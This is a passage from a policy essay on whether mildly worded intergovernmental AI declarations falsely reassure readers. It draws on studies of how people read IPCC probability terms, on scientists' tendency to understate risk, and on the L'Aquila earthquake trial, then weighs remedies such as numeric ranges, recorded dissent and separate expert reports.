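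In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, Budescu's employer. Only 26% of answers in the British and Australian samples were consistent with the official definitions. Putting the numbers beside the words helped in every sample, and doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

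Readers often misunderstand probability terms even when given a table of definitions, and the AI texts have no such table. Readers take every term to mean something closer to 50% than scientists intend, so they underestimate the chance of outcomes described as "very likely" and overestimate the chance of those described as "very unlikely". Most published estimates of the chance of extinction by AI are low. If a declaration had called extinction "very unlikely", many readers would probably have been more worried than the drafters intended. The climate result supports the claim that readers misunderstand hedged wording, but gives little support to the claim that such wording reassures them.

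It also doesn't apply directly to "potential" and "could", the words the drafters of the AI texts used most. Neither word has an agreed probability range, so nobody can check whether a reader has misread it.

Translation adds to the confusion. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more among themselves. The UN publishes its resolutions in six languages, including Chinese, so two governments can endorse the same declaration but understand it to describe different levels of danger.

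### Experts who prefer to understate

Some evidence from climate science suggests that even scientists who choose their own words tend to understate. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) gathered studies that compared past projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and the temperature projections in its later reports were roughly right. Across the studies, Brysse and colleagues found more underestimates than overestimates, a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama".

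They also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011 about the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ice sheet is the better comparison with AI. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, new observations had shown that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC could not model how the flow of ice would change, so it left future changes in flow out of its estimate and explained the omission in a caveat. It published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

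Several IPCC authors told interviewers that this was the best judgment possible at the time, and it may have been. They had considered presenting the range as a probable lower bound, which would have told readers that the missing part would probably raise the estimate. Instead they published a range that excluded the most alarming possibility because it was the hardest to calculate. The UN AI Advisory Body made a similar choice when it confined itself to the near term.

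Brysse and colleagues give two explanations for scientists' caution, which reinforce each other. Scientists value restraint and ask for more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. They also know that colleagues who raise false alarms get criticized. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would put out no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about the future climate were often worse than the scenarios the IPCC published.

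Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is only a hypothesis. It rests on few projections, and several of the studies used overlapping data. Nobody will know until much later this century whether two metres was nearer the truth than 59 centimetres. The same comparison is impossible for AI because there is no record of projected and actual catastrophes.

The pattern of understatement applies best to expert bodies. The UN's scientific panel on AI published only findings on which its members broadly agreed, a rule that would tend to produce understatement. Readers should therefore make some allowance for it in the panel's reports, though nobody can say how much. The pattern applies poorly to summit declarations, because diplomats soften sentences mainly to keep a signatory or protect an industry, rather than from a scientist's fear of being wrong.

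### What officials told the people of L'Aquila

The best-known case of officials reassuring people about a danger that then proved deadly is from L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since October 2008, with more than 100 in March 2009 alone, and an amateur seismologist was alarming residents with predictions that scientists rejected. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses more than 1,100 pages of court documents to reconstruct what officials did next.

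On 30 March Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, phoned a regional politician and told her he was sending the country's leading experts to a meeting in L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". He said the experts would explain that a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy.

The experts met for an hour the following evening. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger. Franco Barberi, who nominally chaired the meeting, also warned that L'Aquila lay in an earthquake zone and that a big earthquake would come sooner or later. But residents heard a different message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, in a television interview recorded before the meeting. "The scientific community tells me there is no danger," he said, according to Scientific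 American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He also suggested that people drink a glass of the local wine.

At 3:32 in the morning on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

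An appeal court cleared all six scientists in November 2014. It acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 of the 29 deaths but not the other 13, and reduced his sentence to two years. Eos, an earth-science magazine, reported that the judges also suspended the sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed the scientists' acquittal on 20 November 2015 and left De Bernardinis's conviction in place, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the country's geophysics institute.

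The courts disagreed about what experts owe the public. The trial judge held that the scientists knew the meeting had a public role and should have corrected anything misleading that officials said. The appeal judges held that the scientists only had to give sound advice, and that the civil protection department alone was responsible for what people heard. Imperiale and Vanclay are not satisfied with the appeal ruling, pointing out that Barberi and a colleague each phoned Bertolaso that night to report that the meeting had gone "as instructed", which they take as a sign of complicity or naivety. Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, thought the advice was technically correct and far from criminal, but said in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* that scientists must take responsibility for how their findings reach the public.

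L'Aquila is a poor comparison for a declaration on AI. De Bernardinis told people outright that there was no danger, and none of the intergovernmental texts contains anything like that. His listeners also had an obvious precaution, going outside, and the earthquake came within a week. Even so, the defence argued that nobody had proved a causal link, and the courts accepted one for fewer than half of the 29 deaths. A citizen who reads the Paris statement has no similar precaution to abandon. If mild wording does harm, it probably does so by leading officials not to fund a testing team or draft a law, which would be much harder to trace.

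The closer parallel is with politicians who speak for experts. The advice included Barberi's warning about a big earthquake, but people heard the version given by an official who had already decided what the advice would be.

### Has anyone cited these texts as grounds for calm?

In the speeches, letters, reports and news articles cited in the preceding sections, no official, company or journalist uses an intergovernmental text on AI as a reason not to worry. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because such a case would most likely appear in lobbyists' submissions, parliamentary debates or ministries' internal papers, and the preceding sections cite hardly any of these.

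The reactions on record tend to show the opposite of false reassurance. Information Age read more alarm into the G7's code than the wording supported. Krishnamurthy and the British government both remarked on what the Paris summit had neglected and attributed the gaps to politics, much as the well-informed reader in the example would. But all of these readers follow the subject professionally, and someone whom a mild text had reassured would have no reason to write about it.

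Politicians who wanted less regulation had other arguments. The members of Congress who opposed California's safety bill in 2024 cited the lack of scientific evidence. At the Paris summit, JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares that speech with one by his predecessor, Kamala Harris, who told the 2023 summit that the United States wanted to address threats to "humanity as a whole". Foreign ministries probably learned more about American intentions from the two speeches than from the wording of either summit's text. Readers had many sources of information about AI risk, which limits how far any single declaration could have misled them.

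Researchers could measure the effect by giving one group the Paris statement and a second group the same statement with a short explanation that any government can have a phrase removed. If the second group rated the danger higher, the difference would be false reassurance in the sense of the example. Legislators' staff would make better subjects than the general public, because their beliefs affect what governments do.

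The charge of false reassurance is hard to reconcile with parts of the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, which were unlikely to convince a minister that anyone had AI under control. The members acknowledged that nobody understood AI well enough to control it fully, and that decision makers are not held accountable for using systems they do not understand. They described existing norms and institutions as a patchwork "full of gaps", added that "practice belies rhetoric", and noted that standards bodies had no agreed definition of a term as basic as safety.

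The minister could still conclude that the worst harms from AI would be limited. The opening pages of the summary, which contain most of these admissions, mention risks including bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use and autonomous weapons. Extinction comes up only near the end. Many people believe that governments have regulated social media badly, but few of them expect it to kill millions. The Advisory Body said clearly that existing institutions were inadequate, but gave readers much less help in judging how bad the consequences might be.

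### Three ways to avoid misleading readers

All the evidence from climate science and L'Aquila was available before the Bletchley summit, so drafters could have guarded against false reassurance by stating uncertainty openly, recording dissent, or publishing the experts' text separately from the negotiated one.

Budescu recommends putting a range of numbers beside every probability word and letting authors narrow the range when they have grounds to. The main drawback is false precision, which Budescu notes is why most people prefer words when expressing uncertainty themselves. With AI, the range would also be very wide, judging by how far experts disagreed in the 2022 forecasting tournament, so campaigners and lobbyists could each quote whichever end suited them. Budescu's experiment also tested words to which scientists had already assigned probabilities, so it can't show that numbers would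 help where no such agreement exists.

Authors could avoid most of this by stating what they left out. The IPCC could have written that sea level might rise further than its range because it had excluded changes in the flow of ice. Likewise, the Advisory Body could have written that it had assessed only near-term risks and that some longer-term ones might be far worse. The drawback is that authors have to say whether what they omitted would make the outlook better or worse, and a sceptic on the panel may reasonably ask how they know. In a declaration, every government would also have to accept the sentence, and negotiating it could take days that delegates wanted for something else.

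Recording dissent deals more directly with the mistake in the example, because readers learn how the wording came about. The Advisory Body allowed for disagreement among its members but did not say who disagreed or about what, so a reader can't tell whether half the members or none wanted a stronger paragraph on loss of control. According to Bommasani, the IPCC's authors work towards agreement through discussion, without voting. If they can't agree, they can set out the competing interpretations, and the reports attach dissenting comments from authors or reviewers.

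He admires this process and wants NeurIPS, the AI conference, to learn from it. But the ice-sheet case suggests it has limits, because most readers remember a number better than a note about disagreement. The IPCC reported that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of Antarctica, and critics still thought the published range gave too mild an impression.

Dissent can also do damage. One member with an eccentric view may get as much attention as all the others combined, and opponents of a report will quote whichever dissent suits them. Experts who work for a government or an AI company may face pressure if their names are attached to a position. Publishing a count without names, such as "eleven of forty members would have used stronger language", would reduce that pressure. Recording dissent is harder among governments. At the UN, delegates can already explain their objections on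 the record, as the Americans and Ukrainians did when the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel. But a summit host wants a show of unity, and a government that expects a public list of dissenters may prefer not to sign.

Keeping the expert text separate from the negotiated one lets diplomats use mild wording without censoring the scientists. Governments did this with the *International AI Safety Report*, which they commissioned at Bletchley and which appeared in time for the Paris summit. Bommasani calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, and thinks the summits are too entangled in geopolitics to settle scientific questions. By his account, however, the report took 96 experts and a dedicated staff many months of work. The separation also allows governments to treat the danger as a subject for the experts, and in Paris they left existential risk out of their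 own statement.

L'Aquila shows what can go wrong when the experts' text is not public. The formal minutes of the meeting are dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake. Until then, residents had no written record of Barberi's warning to compare with what De Bernardinis had said on television. If the scientists had published a page of their own on the night of the meeting, some residents might have seen that the scientists' advice was less comforting than the official version.

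For diplomats, a separate expert text is the most practical of these options because it doesn't require governments to agree on the science. But it works only if people find it, and most people who hear about a summit will hear about the declaration rather than the expert text. The drafters could add a sentence to the declaration that names the expert report and gives its most serious finding without endorsing it, though any government could have that sentence removed.
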